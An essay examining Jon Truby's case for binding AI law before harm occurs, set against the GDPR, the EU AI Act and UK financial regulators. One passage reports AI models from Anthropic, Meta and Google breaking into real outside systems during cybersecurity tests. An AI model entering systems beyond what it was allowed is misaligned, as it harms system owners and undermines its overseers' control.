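# Jon Truby's case for regulating AI before harm occurs

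## Who Jon Truby is and what he means by regulating AI in advance

Jon Truby is a legal scholar who has argued since 2020 that governments should pass binding laws on artificial intelligence before it does serious harm. He thinks companies' own promises and ethics codes are not enough, so the law must impose duties on companies, with inspections to check that they comply. He also wants rules that leave firms willing to keep developing AI, and he argues that early laws protect innovation because a disaster in an unregulated field would probably lead to harsher ones.

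Truby studied law at Newcastle University in England, practised in the City of London and returned to Newcastle for a doctorate on environmental tax law. According to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*, he worked at Qatar University from 2010 to 2023 as an associate professor and director of its Centre for Law and Development. Most of his main writing on AI regulation dates from those years. By early 2025 he had moved to the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where he leads the centre's research on AI and technology law as a visiting research associate professor. His work there includes *International Law Responses to Planetary Threats* (Truby, 2025), which treats AI as both a problem for sustainability and a possible solution.

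Truby also chairs the Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Technology Law at the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers with national branches. The association's executive council approved the new committee and appointed him on 18 May 2025. The committee has a four-year mandate, which includes drafting guidelines and model instruments, and NUS Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Rafael Dean Brown, a frequent co-author of Truby's, as one of its two co-rapporteurs. Truby is also a participating expert in a group on computing and climate at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the OECD's profile of him, *Jon Truby, PhD*, now calls the Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience.

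The post closest to his own argument is the UNESCO Chair on Artificial Intelligence Law and Sustainability, a research and teaching programme that the Singapore centre hosts under a UNESCO scheme for universities. The programme covers legal frameworks for accountable AI and the technology's environmental impact, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *Dr Jon Truby appointed UNESCO Chair on Artificial Intelligence Law and Sustainability*. Truby held the Chair by May 2026, when he lectured in Hanoi on AI in Southeast Asia. He argued there, much as he had for six years, that the benefits of AI in health, farming or clean energy depend on "enforceable governance frameworks". NUS Centre for International Law's *UNESCO Chair ASEAN Lecture Series in Vietnam* (2026), a report he helped to write, records that phrase among the lecture's main propositions.

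### The main texts

Five publications carry most of the argument.

- Truby (2018), in *Fintech and the city*, proposed reforms to the UK scheme under which new financial firms test products with a regulator. He wrote it alone, and AI is not its subject.
- Truby, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence to benefit the UN Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), set out the case for pre-emptive AI law, again as sole author. The Sustainable Development Goals, or SDGs, are 17 aims that the UN adopted in 2015 with a target date of 2030.
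- Truby, Brown and Dahdal (2020), in *Banking on AI*, applied the case to finance. Andrew Dahdal was a colleague of Truby and Brown at Qatar University.
- Truby, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications*, proposed supervised testing as a complement to strict rules on compensation. The other authors were Imad Antoine Ibrahim and Oriol Caudevilla Parellada.
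- Zaidan, Truby and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid global governance for responsible and inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an eighteenth SDG, on AI. Esmat Zaidan is the lead author, with Truby, Ibrahim and Thomas Hoppe.

Truby is the sole author of only the first two. He shares the views in the other three with his co-authors, and the papers don't specify who contributed which part. This matters most for the SDG 18 article. In 2020 Truby wanted principles turned into enforceable regulation. Six years later Zaidan and colleagues proposed a new UN goal as a "politically feasible, soft-law mechanism", meaning one that no court could enforce. The two proposals are compatible if the goal is a step towards national laws, but they are different, and it would be a mistake to interpret the earlier one in light of the later.

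### The law as it stood in 2019 and 2020

When Truby wrote the 2020 articles, governments had agreed on a good many principles for AI and had turned very few of them into law. The OECD (2019) adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence at a ministerial meeting on 22 and 23 May 2019. It contains five principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. human-centred values and fairness
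3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

This was the first AI standard agreed between governments. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that it is not legally binding. A state that adheres to it makes a political commitment. After revising the principles in May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union.

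In April 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which were not binding but were meant to inform later legal reform. Truby and colleagues drew a list of seven emerging elements from these guidelines and the OECD principles, and regarded it as a starting point for legislation. The list overlaps heavily with the OECD's five principles and adds human oversight of AI systems and the protection of personal data. Truby's own SDG article, which used the 2018 draft of the EU guidelines, went further than both bodies by arguing that national governments ought to put the OECD principles "not just into policy but into AI governance regulations".

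Both 2020 articles use the phrase "Wild West", which is a fair description of AI-specific law at the time. According to Truby and colleagues, no jurisdiction placed significant legal obligations on AI developers or financial institutions to follow the international principles. But banks were still bound by their licences, data protection law and anti-discrimination law, which applied to a loan decision whether a clerk or a program made it. In a case described in the SDG article, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal needed no AI statute to find an automated credit assessment illegal. The assessment had profiled the applicant by factors such as gender, age and language, without considering the person's own income and finances. Since general law already gave some remedy to people affected by such decisions, Truby's complaint is best understood as being about missing duties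 on the people who design and deploy AI.

The nearest thing to a binding rule on AI was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Suppose a bank's software scores loan applicants and refuses everyone below a threshold, with no employee involved. Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives each applicant a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply in any one of three cases:

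- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the applicant and the bank;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the applicant has explicitly consented.

Even then, the bank must give the applicant some protection, which may include the right to have a person intervene, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The bank also cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends, because a purely formal confirmation does not count as a human decision, according to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*.

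*Banking on AI* misstates part of Article 22. Truby and colleagues quote the text correctly, with an "or" between the exceptions, but earlier they write that it permits no credit-scoring system without a human in it, and later they describe consent, contractual necessity and legal authorisation as if a bank had to satisfy all three. One is enough, so a bank that obtains explicit consent may lend by algorithm alone, provided it supplies the safeguards. If anything, the mistake helps their argument, because the one binding rule they could point to allowed more fully automated lending than they supposed.

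The law has changed considerably since then. In 2024 the EU passed its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into tiers of risk. The UK has moved in the opposite direction on Article 22 and replaced its own version. The new Article 22B, *Restrictions on automated decision-making*, limits solely automated decisions that use specially protected kinds of personal data, such as health records. The wish to legislate early has also spread well beyond Truby. Zaidan and Ibrahim (2024) observed in *AI Governance in a Complex and Rapidly Changing World* that many jurisdictions have sought a legal response "before measurable harm occurs", but they also found that a lack of technical capability had left regulators inert.

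### The vocabulary, with one bank as the example

The bank with the loan-scoring software can also illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose the software detects that people from certain districts default more often, and begins to reject applicants from those districts who would have repaid. Nobody at the bank intended this, and the statistics may be accurate, but the applicants are denied loans because of where they live. Truby and colleagues use a nearly identical example.

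Proactive regulation, which Truby also calls pre-emptive, means that binding rules were in place before the harm happened, so the law already required the bank to test its system for such effects. Under reactive regulation, the testing requirement comes after newspapers have found the refused applicants. Financial law has often developed reactively, most visibly after the crisis of 2007–2008.

*Banking on AI* calls for rules "prior to any financial harm occurring". In the SDG article, however, Truby says that AI has already harmed people, chiefly through biased decisions, and that a "grave harm" on a scale that causes public outrage is still to come. On that account, a law against biased lending would already be too late for some borrowers. The most consistent reading of his position is therefore that the law should come before the large public failure, rather than before any harm at all.

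Under self-regulation, the bank writes its own fairness code, checks its own compliance and faces no legal penalty for a breach. Soft law standards, such as the OECD principles and the SDGs, usually come from states or international bodies. A government can endorse them and the bank can print them in its annual report, but a refused applicant cannot sue on them. Truby objects to both arrangements because the bank can ignore the standard without legal penalty.

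An algorithmic audit is an inspection to check that a system meets a set standard. Truby quotes a fairly modest definition, in which auditors examine the inputs and outputs for bias and harm but do not try to work out how the system operates internally. At the bank, an auditor would compare who applied with who got a loan. The auditor could do this even if the scoring model were a "black box", a system whose steps from data to decision no one can follow.

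Liability rules determine who pays once harm has occurred. Under fault-based liability, a refused applicant has to show that the bank failed to take due care, perhaps by skipping a test that a competent lender would have run. Under strict liability, the bank pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023) makes the same point about AI developers, who are liable "even when acting with due diligence". A liability law can be proactive in Truby's sense, even though money moves only after somebody has suffered a loss. A legislature can enact the law years earlier, and a bank that knows it will pay for harm has a reason to be careful from the start.

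A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial with a time limit. The bank would offer its scored loans to a limited number of customers while the regulator watched, and the regulator might relax some rules during the trial. The bank learns whether its product can comply, and the regulator sees how the product behaves. Truby came to the idea through finance, in his 2018 article on the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. He and his co-authors later applied it to high-risk AI.

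### Acting early, acting with precaution, and grading by risk

These address different questions, and a law can do any one of them without the others, although discussions of AI law often treat them as a single policy.

Acting early is a matter of timing, so a law can be early without being precautionary or graded by risk. Suppose that, before any bank has automated its lending, a parliament requires all lenders to give written reasons for every refusal. This law is not precautionary, because it restricts nothing on suspicion and rests on long experience of unfair refusals by human lenders. Nor is it graded by risk, because the same duty covers a small overdraft and a mortgage.

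A government takes a precautionary approach when it restricts an activity because it may cause serious harm, before anyone has proved that it does. This can happen long after a technology comes into use. For example, a regulator might suspend a scoring system that banks had used for ten years because of complaints that statisticians still disputed.

Risk-based regulation imposes heavier duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. After a proven lending scandal, for example, a legislature might require demanding tests for credit scoring and leave banks' customer-service chatbots alone. That law would be risk-based even though the legislature acted after the harm had occurred and been fully proven.

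In the 2020 articles, Truby argues firmly for acting early. The SDG article is also partly precautionary, because he would have developers show that their software benefits the SDGs and would let a country reject software that fails this test without first proving that it had done damage. Grading by risk becomes prominent only in the 2021 article on high-risk AI. Evidence that bans based on mere suspicion are harmful weakens the case for the precautionary part of his programme, but it doesn't settle whether a lighter law, passed just as early, would do much harm.

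## The argument for acting before harm, premise by premise

Neither of the 2020 articles sets out its argument in steps, but both rely on the same four premises:

1. AI already in use can do serious harm to people and to the financial system.
2. The companies that build and use AI will not restrain themselves.
3. If serious harm comes while AI is still unregulated, governments will respond with hasty, severe laws that damage useful AI.
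4. Governments that act before then can write better rules.

Truby and his co-authors conclude that governments should adopt binding rules now. Someone who cares only about protecting borrowers could reach that conclusion without the premise about a crackdown. Truby includes that premise for readers who care mainly about innovation. It is the most distinctive part of his case and has the least evidence behind it.

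### AI already in use can do serious harm

Truby called the AI of 2020 "immature and unsophisticated" and objected that institutions already trusted it with important decisions. In finance, he and his co-authors worried most about biased lending, advice that nobody can explain, and shocks that spread between banks.

Truby's evidence is strongest on bias, though most of it comes from outside lending. He cites software that rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white ones, and research on errors in facial recognition. The only decided credit case he cites is the Finnish tribunal's ruling, and his example of a lender that rejects applicants by district is hypothetical. Still, it is reasonable to expect the same problem in lending, because a model that learns from past human decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them.

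Opaque advice is a problem because a financial adviser has to show that a recommendation suited the client and involved no conflict of interest. If the recommendation comes from a black box, neither the client nor the regulator can check this. If the model also adjusts its own settings, it is hard to decide who is at fault for a bad result. Truby and colleagues mention two disputes. In one, an adviser deleted a risk control from an investment model and clients never learned of it. In the other, a client who had lost $20 million through an algorithm's trades was suing in London. The losses were real, but the first case was mainly about human misconduct, and clients in both cases could use existing law.

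The fear of contagion is that banks now share so much data and so many systems that a fault in one can quickly reach others. The 2020 article gives no example of AI causing this. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted the more advanced forms of AI in a way that threatened the whole system (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank is working on simulations of "herding", in which many AI trading agents sell in response to the same fall in prices, which pushes prices lower and causes more selling.

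On present evidence, then, the premise is sound for discrimination. For a financial shock it was a forecast in 2020 and it remains one.

### Companies will not restrain themselves

According to Truby, the large technology companies have "proven beyond doubt" that nobody can trust them to regulate themselves. He points out that authorities had investigated Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple over competition, data protection, state aid and tax, and sometimes fined them record sums. His main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the personal data of some 87 million Facebook users. Truby says the data was used to manipulate voters in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. In October 2020, after his article appeared, the UK's Information Commissioner contradicted the Brexit claim, reporting that the firm had taken no part in the referendum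 campaign beyond some early enquiries.

The larger problem is that these cases mostly concern binding law. Competition and data protection law carry penalties, and on Truby's account the companies broke them anyway. It is fair to argue that a company willing to risk a fine is unlikely to keep a promise that carries none, but then the binding law he proposes might not deter these companies either. Tax is the weakest comparison, because a company that arranges its affairs to pay little tax may be acting lawfully, and those arrangements are poor evidence of whether it would test a credit model for bias.

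Later evidence was better because it concerned promises about AI itself. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments to the US government that date from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

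These scores depend on what companies have disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so could still get zero. The study therefore shows that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies kept their word, but it doesn't prove that most broke it. This supports Truby's demand for independent audits more strongly than it supports his claim about the companies' character.

In the finance article, Truby and colleagues give a less accusing and more convincing version of the premise. They trace large financial crises mainly to "poor internal governance", and they think it highly improbable that a firm would deliberately program an AI system to discriminate. But a well-meaning bank can still run an unfair model for years without noticing, particularly if nobody requires it to check. On this version, voluntary codes fail because firms make mistakes and have little reason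 to look for them, so the premise doesn't depend on Facebook's history.

### Serious harm will provoke a damaging crackdown

Truby expects an AI system to do grave harm and the public to react with outrage. Legislators will then pass "knee-jerk hardline, poorly-designed legislation" that severely restricts AI, and society will lose benefits that better rules would have preserved. In his conclusion, he calls both the harm and the crackdown inevitable if adoption stays uncontrolled. By this reasoning, countries that avoid regulating AI to attract technology companies are short-sighted, because they will end up with stricter rules than the ones they avoided.

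Truby and colleagues model this premise on the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In their account, regulators had tolerated the risks that inflated the US housing market. After the crash, they added a great deal of regulation, often unpredictably, which brought heavy compliance costs and larger penalties. Truby and colleagues expect a similar shock from AI to provoke a similar reaction against AI.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because banks were already extensively regulated before 2007 and Truby blames the regulators for mishandling the crisis. That makes 2008 closer to an example of supervisors who had rules but misjudged the danger than of an industry without rules. Supervisors could equally misjudge the danger under an early AI law.

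The cost of the later rules also doesn't show that they did more harm than good, because regulators learn from crises what to regulate. Truby and colleagues name insufficient capital (too little of a bank's own money to absorb losses) and insufficient liquidity (too little cash to meet withdrawals) among the features of badly governed banks. They then list the Basel III standards on capital and liquidity among the burdens that followed the crisis. Those standards came late, but they addressed weaknesses that the crisis had exposed. Truby and colleagues also observe that innovations often follow a crisis. One of their examples of useful AI, software that helps banks comply with regulation, developed partly in response to the post-crisis rules.

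Truby also weakens the backlash premise in his SDG article, where he writes that the harm AI has already done has gone "relatively unnoticed". If so, serious harm does not reliably cause outrage. When a thousand borrowers are wrongly refused loans and each knows only about their own refusal, there may never be a scandal. This is a good reason to legislate early, since otherwise nobody might legislate at all, but it is not the reason Truby gives. The backlash premise applies only to harm that is sudden and visible and has an obvious culprit.

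In 2020, Truby and colleagues wrote that stringent regulation of AI in finance could result either from a shock or from cautious policymakers acting in advance, and they thought the cautious policymakers were the more likely cause. A government can therefore over-regulate even if it acts before harm occurs.

Events in 2026 partly tested the premise. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced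 the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

Truby's prediction about what follows grave harm is still untested, because the break-ins were far smaller than the harm he has in mind. The timing alone doesn't show that they caused the bill, which had not passed by early December. A supporter of Truby could still say that this is how a crackdown begins, since the bill is severe and would restrict much that is useful if its definitions cover existing AI, as Reason's headline says. But the harshest proposal of the year was also largely pre-emptive, which is awkward for Truby. Its main target is a technology that its sponsors want to stop before anyone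 builds it.

### Rules written early can be written well

Truby promises "well-designed regulations" that need not become "a bureaucratic nightmare", and Truby and colleagues want early intervention that is targeted and balanced. Neither article argues at any length that early rules will have these qualities. The implied reasoning is that legislators who are not facing public anger have time to think, and that they already have a good outline in the international principles.

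David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma.

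Truby recognizes the later half of the problem. He complains of "passive adoption", meaning that companies and public bodies deployed AI so fast that society never had the chance to decide whether it wanted it. He says much less about early ignorance. The finance article comes closer to addressing it, admitting that regulators will struggle to find the right level of intervention and asking whether they should watch the whole financial system or the conduct of individual firms.

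The EU's experience shows the difficulty of legislating early. In April 2021 the European Commission published a draft AI Act that graded AI systems largely by their intended purpose, such as scoring loan applicants. A general-purpose language model has no single purpose to grade, because the same model can write a poem or assess a borrower. The draft had no separate rules for such models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the final Act of 2024 has a chapter on these models. A parliament that had followed Truby's advice in 2020 would have known even less. But the EU filled the gap before it passed the law, so the example is evidence that early drafts need revising, not that early legislation is hopeless.

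Truby does not answer Collingridge in either article, but a reply can be reconstructed from his proposals. A law can state broad duties that don't depend on knowing how the technology will develop. For example, a parliament can require banks to explain their refusals and check them for discrimination without predicting which models banks will use in ten years. Continual audits then supply the knowledge legislators lacked, because auditors keep looking for new problems as systems change. This is fairly close to Collingridge's own advice to prefer decisions that are easy to monitor and correct.

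The reply works better for some duties than for others. Suppose the law requires a bank's credit scoring to be fair. An auditor could check whether two groups of applicants receive loans at the same rate, or whether people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a model that passes one test will often fail the other. A broad principle leaves the choice of test to a regulator or a court, which may know no more than the legislators did. Until one of them decides, the bank cannot be sure what the law requires, and this uncertainty itself burdens innovation.

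### The risks of regulating

Both articles recommend acting before harm occurs, but neither names the precautionary principle as the basis for its argument. The SDG article's argument is still partly precautionary, so the standard objection to precaution applies to it.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made that objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Taken strictly, the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm. But both regulating and doing nothing can cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option and gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks it seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, a regulator who delays a new medicine protects patients from side effects but may also let other patients die of the disease. Sunstein does not object to weaker versions, which hold only that a lack of proof does not justify inaction.

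Truby's backlash premise is about the risks of regulation, but he counts those risks mainly against regulation that comes late. He notes that 1.7 billion adults have no bank account, and that AI could help people without a credit history to borrow. If a country rejects lending software because its developer can't yet prove a benefit, some of those people will go without loans, and they are as hard to see as the borrowers whom a biased model refuses. Truby recognises this harm in principle when he says that rules should not deter developers from innovating and investing. Sunstein's objection is that a government has to estimate the harm case by case before deciding that caution favours the rule.

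### Why governments wait, and the dispute in Britain

If early rules serve everyone, including the industry, the argument has to explain why governments are reluctant to pass them. Truby and colleagues suggest regulatory inertia and a fear of losing the global AI race by seeming hostile to the technology. They find it especially odd that financial regulators were cautious about digital currencies but let banks experiment with AI. Their explanation is tentative, and the articles present no interviews or documents in which officials give these reasons.

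Fear of falling behind in the AI race would make it rational for each country to wait to regulate, even if waiting were bad for all of them. A government that regulates alone risks driving companies away, while AI development elsewhere continues much as before. Truby therefore prefers countries to adopt rules jointly. In *Diplomacy in the age of AI*, Truby, Dahdal and colleagues (2026) describe AI as a strategic asset over which the United States, China and the EU compete, and they treat regulation as one of the instruments of that competition, alongside infrastructure and technical standards. If they are right, a state that writes rules early may gain influence over others, and the fear of falling behind is at least partly mistaken.

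It can be hard to agree on whether a regulator is waiting at all, as a recent argument in Britain shows. On 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. It accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The authorities replied on 16 April, according to the inquiry record, UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025).

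The Bank of England rejected the label. Breeden called the Bank's approach "proactive" and listed its work on AI, including principles for managing the risks of banks' models, a regular survey of AI use and meetings with firms. The Treasury replied that firms must already manage AI risks under existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pointed to its general duties on how firms treat consumers and on senior managers' personal responsibility.

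The Bank watches closely, applies rules that cover any technology, and leaves open whether AI needs more, so it is not proactive in Truby's sense. This approach avoids the risk of writing detailed rules for the wrong technology, but it depends on supervisors noticing trouble in time, which they failed to do before 2008.

The Committee and the Bank differed only slightly on stress tests. The Committee wanted tests designed specifically for market shocks driven by AI, and the Bank agreed that these were valuable and said it was developing AI scenarios for its broader testing. The disagreement over technology suppliers better shows the limits of legislating early. Britain already has a regime under which the Treasury can designate a company, such as a cloud provider on which many banks depend, as a "critical third party" and so bring it under the financial regulators' oversight. The regulators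 published the final rules in November 2024, before any disaster, much as Truby would wish. But by April 2026 the Treasury had designated nobody, so the regime was not yet protecting anyone. The Committee demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and the Treasury said it expected to make its first decisions by then.

The FCA has since moved further, mainly by studying and explaining. In July 2026 it published a review of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. Among other things, the review recommended that the FCA "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", which separates activities that need the regulator's authorisation from those that don't. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about moving a pension may be getting something close to regulated advice from a company outside the perimeter. Mills recommended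 a study of such models within three to six months rather than an immediate extension of the perimeter. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government for new powers or leave things as they are, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The existing duties concerning consumers and senior managers would stay, with some clarification likely, as A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes.

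In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). A month later, its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents for financial services. The regulator faces Collingridge's dilemma. It is right that it doesn't yet know enough about how people use chatbots for financial decisions to write good rules for them, but more people will come to rely on chatbots while it finds out.

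## What the law would require, and how far it is risk-based

Truby's alternative to waiting is a set of rules for AI in general, whoever makes it and whatever it does. Truby spreads them through his SDG article and presents some as options for legislators, but they come to five:

1. Developers must follow the OECD principles as a matter of law.
2. Auditors must check each system for as long as it is in use.
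3. Each system must have a clear benefit to the SDGs.
4. Programmers who work on AI should hold a professional certificate.
5. Countries should keep out software that breaks the rules, including software from abroad.

Truby illustrates what a binding principle might involve with software that enforcement agencies use to detect money laundering. A program that has learned to spot laundering has also learned which transfers escape notice, so it would be valuable to criminals. The OECD's safety principle calls for risk management at every stage of a system's life. A regulator could apply this principle by limiting which staff have access, requiring immediate reports of any breach, and insisting on a failsafe that takes the program offline if someone tries to copy it. These duties are sensible, but the principle doesn't specify them, so someone would have to write such rules for each kind of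 system.

The audits have to be continual because a system that keeps learning may develop a bias after passing its first inspection. Truby points to tools the Hong Kong Monetary Authority proposed for banks. One compares results for advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and another adjusts approval thresholds to narrow the gap between the groups. He thinks the same tools could work outside banking.

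The certificate would show that a programmer had trained in bias and inclusion. Truby compares programmers with engineers, lawyers and doctors, and reports that none of the professional courses he reviewed taught these subjects. A company that outsourced its coding to a poorer country would have to ensure that its contractors met the standard, much as some companies check their suppliers for child labour. The certificate requirement is probably the weakest of the five rules. Biased lending often starts with the data or with a bank's decision about what to predict, and the programmer may not control either. A good audit would catch the problem regardless of who wrote the code.

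Import limits would extend the other rules to foreign developers. Truby assumes that nobody writes software without a sizeable market in mind, so if the whole EU banned non-compliant software, developers elsewhere would follow its rules to avoid losing access to its more than 500 million consumers. That figure includes the UK, which left the EU a few days before the journal accepted his article. Without the UK, it is about 450 million. His model is the EU's emission standards for cars, which encourage manufacturers to develop low-carbon vehicles even if their own governments don't require them.

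Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, calls this influence the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she argues that it depends partly on whether a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for the strict market. Carmakers often do, because a second production line is expensive. Software companies have more choice, since they can switch off a feature only for European users. The effect also depends on the market being large. If a small developing country imposed the same ban, developers might stay away, and its people would lose the software while developers kept building it the same way. Import limits therefore suit the EU better than the developing countries that Truby most wants to protect.

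### Who would apply the benefit test?

Truby bases the benefit test on the first OECD principle, which holds that AI should benefit people and the planet. He turns this general aim for AI into a condition that each system must meet. Auditors would check that a system still met the condition after it went on sale. Truby doesn't say who would decide what counts as a benefit or how large it would have to be.

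Making a video game with AI-controlled characters employs people, which helps with SDG 8 on decent work, and players may enjoy the game, which could count towards well-being under SDG 3. But it does nothing for hunger or the climate. The owner of an automated trading system could argue that it helps businesses raise money by making markets cheaper to use, while a critic could reply that it mainly enriches its owner. If the regulator accepts any plausible link to a goal, every developer will cite jobs and growth and every system will pass, but if it demands proof of the link, it will ban a lot of harmless software.

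The goals can also conflict. Truby cites research by Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues, who found that AI could help with 128 of the SDGs' targets and hinder 58. There are 169 targets, so at least 17 are in both groups. Truby gives the example of Uber, which can create freelance work in a developing country while taking business from local taxi companies and sending the profits abroad. The work counts in Uber's favour under SDG 8, but the lost income may count against it under SDG 10, on inequality. The article gives no way to tell whether Uber would pass.

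A benefit test is workable if officials write detailed criteria for it. To count as environmentally sustainable under the EU's Taxonomy Regulation of 2020, an economic activity must contribute substantially to one of six objectives and do no significant harm to the other five. Applying this test has required long technical criteria for each kind of activity, and the only consequence of failing is that the activity can't be labelled sustainable. Truby's test covers many more aims, and a system that failed it could be shut out of the market. A narrower rule, under which a regulator could reject software that did significant harm to one of the SDGs, would keep much of the protection and still allow the video game.

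### One standard for banks and their regulators

The finance article has no benefit test. Truby and colleagues want legislators to turn the international principles into financial rules and to apply them equally to firms that serve customers with AI, firms that use AI to comply with the law, and regulators that use it to supervise. They predict a different distortion if the law favours any of the three:

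- **Regulators.** Their software could search people's online data and flag transactions without anyone checking the results. Firms would have to answer for conduct that a human inspector would have recognised as harmless, at a cost to the whole economy.
- **Firms' compliance work.** A bank could send its regulator data that none of its employees had looked at. Its staff would gradually stop treating compliance as their own responsibility.
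- **Services to customers.** Firms could become careless with personal data and discriminate against applicants. Weak cybersecurity at individual firms could grow into a threat to whole markets.

Truby and colleagues give no cases to support these predictions, but their warnings about compliance and supervision are useful because, as they observe, discussion has concentrated on the AI that firms use in the market. A customer whose account a bank freezes on a false suspicion of money laundering may suffer more than one who can't get a credit card. Still, equal treatment can't mean identical duties. A lender can tell an applicant which facts counted against her, but an investigator who told a suspected launderer which pattern had raised suspicion would help him avoid detection.

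Many regulators doubt that banks need special AI rules. Most financial law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies in the same way whether a bank relies on a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) found that guidance on AI mostly repeats themes already in financial rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection. They suggest that this may be why most financial authorities have not written separate rules. They also cite an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, in which most respondents had no plans for new regulations on AI in finance.

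Truby and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that existing law places no significant obligation on anyone to follow the AI principles. This answer is weak by itself, because if existing rules already require a bank to treat customers fairly and justify its advice, a second duty to do the same adds little except paperwork. They give a better answer in their discussion of liability, where they ask whether the programmer of an investment platform could be responsible for the platform's results. Financial law mainly binds the bank. It often doesn't cover the company that built the model, and the bank may be unable to examine the model.

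Crisanto and colleagues also find gaps. They think regulators may need to specify when a person must intervene, how explainable a model has to be, and how to oversee the few large technology companies that supply banks with cloud and AI services. Their findings support specific additions to financial law, which would be compatible with the targeted intervention Truby and colleagues recommend, but they don't show a need for a separate code.

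### The EU's four tiers

The EU's AI Act covers every sector, as Truby's proposed law would, but its duties vary with what the AI is for. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Ban |
| High | Credit scoring | Detailed duties before and after the system goes on sale |
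| Limited | A bank's customer-service chatbot | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or none | A spam filter or a video game | No new duties |

The Act bans nine practices. The ninth ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied only since 2 December 2026. Legislators added it after "nudification" apps had spread, so a law meant to prevent harm has grown partly in reaction to it.

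A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and essential services. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

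Annex III classes AI as high-risk when it is used for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The credit entry, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". Truby and colleagues had worried that life insurers could refuse people cover because of illnesses that are more common in their ethnic group. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit entry, but Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, points out that the insurance entry has no such exemption.

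The Act rejects the equal treatment that Truby and colleagues wanted. It places heavy duties on AI that decides who gets a loan but exempts most fraud detection in banking from them. Its preamble also keeps some anti-money-laundering analysis by public authorities out of the high-risk tier. If Truby and colleagues are right, banks and authorities will come to rely on detection software that nobody checks properly.

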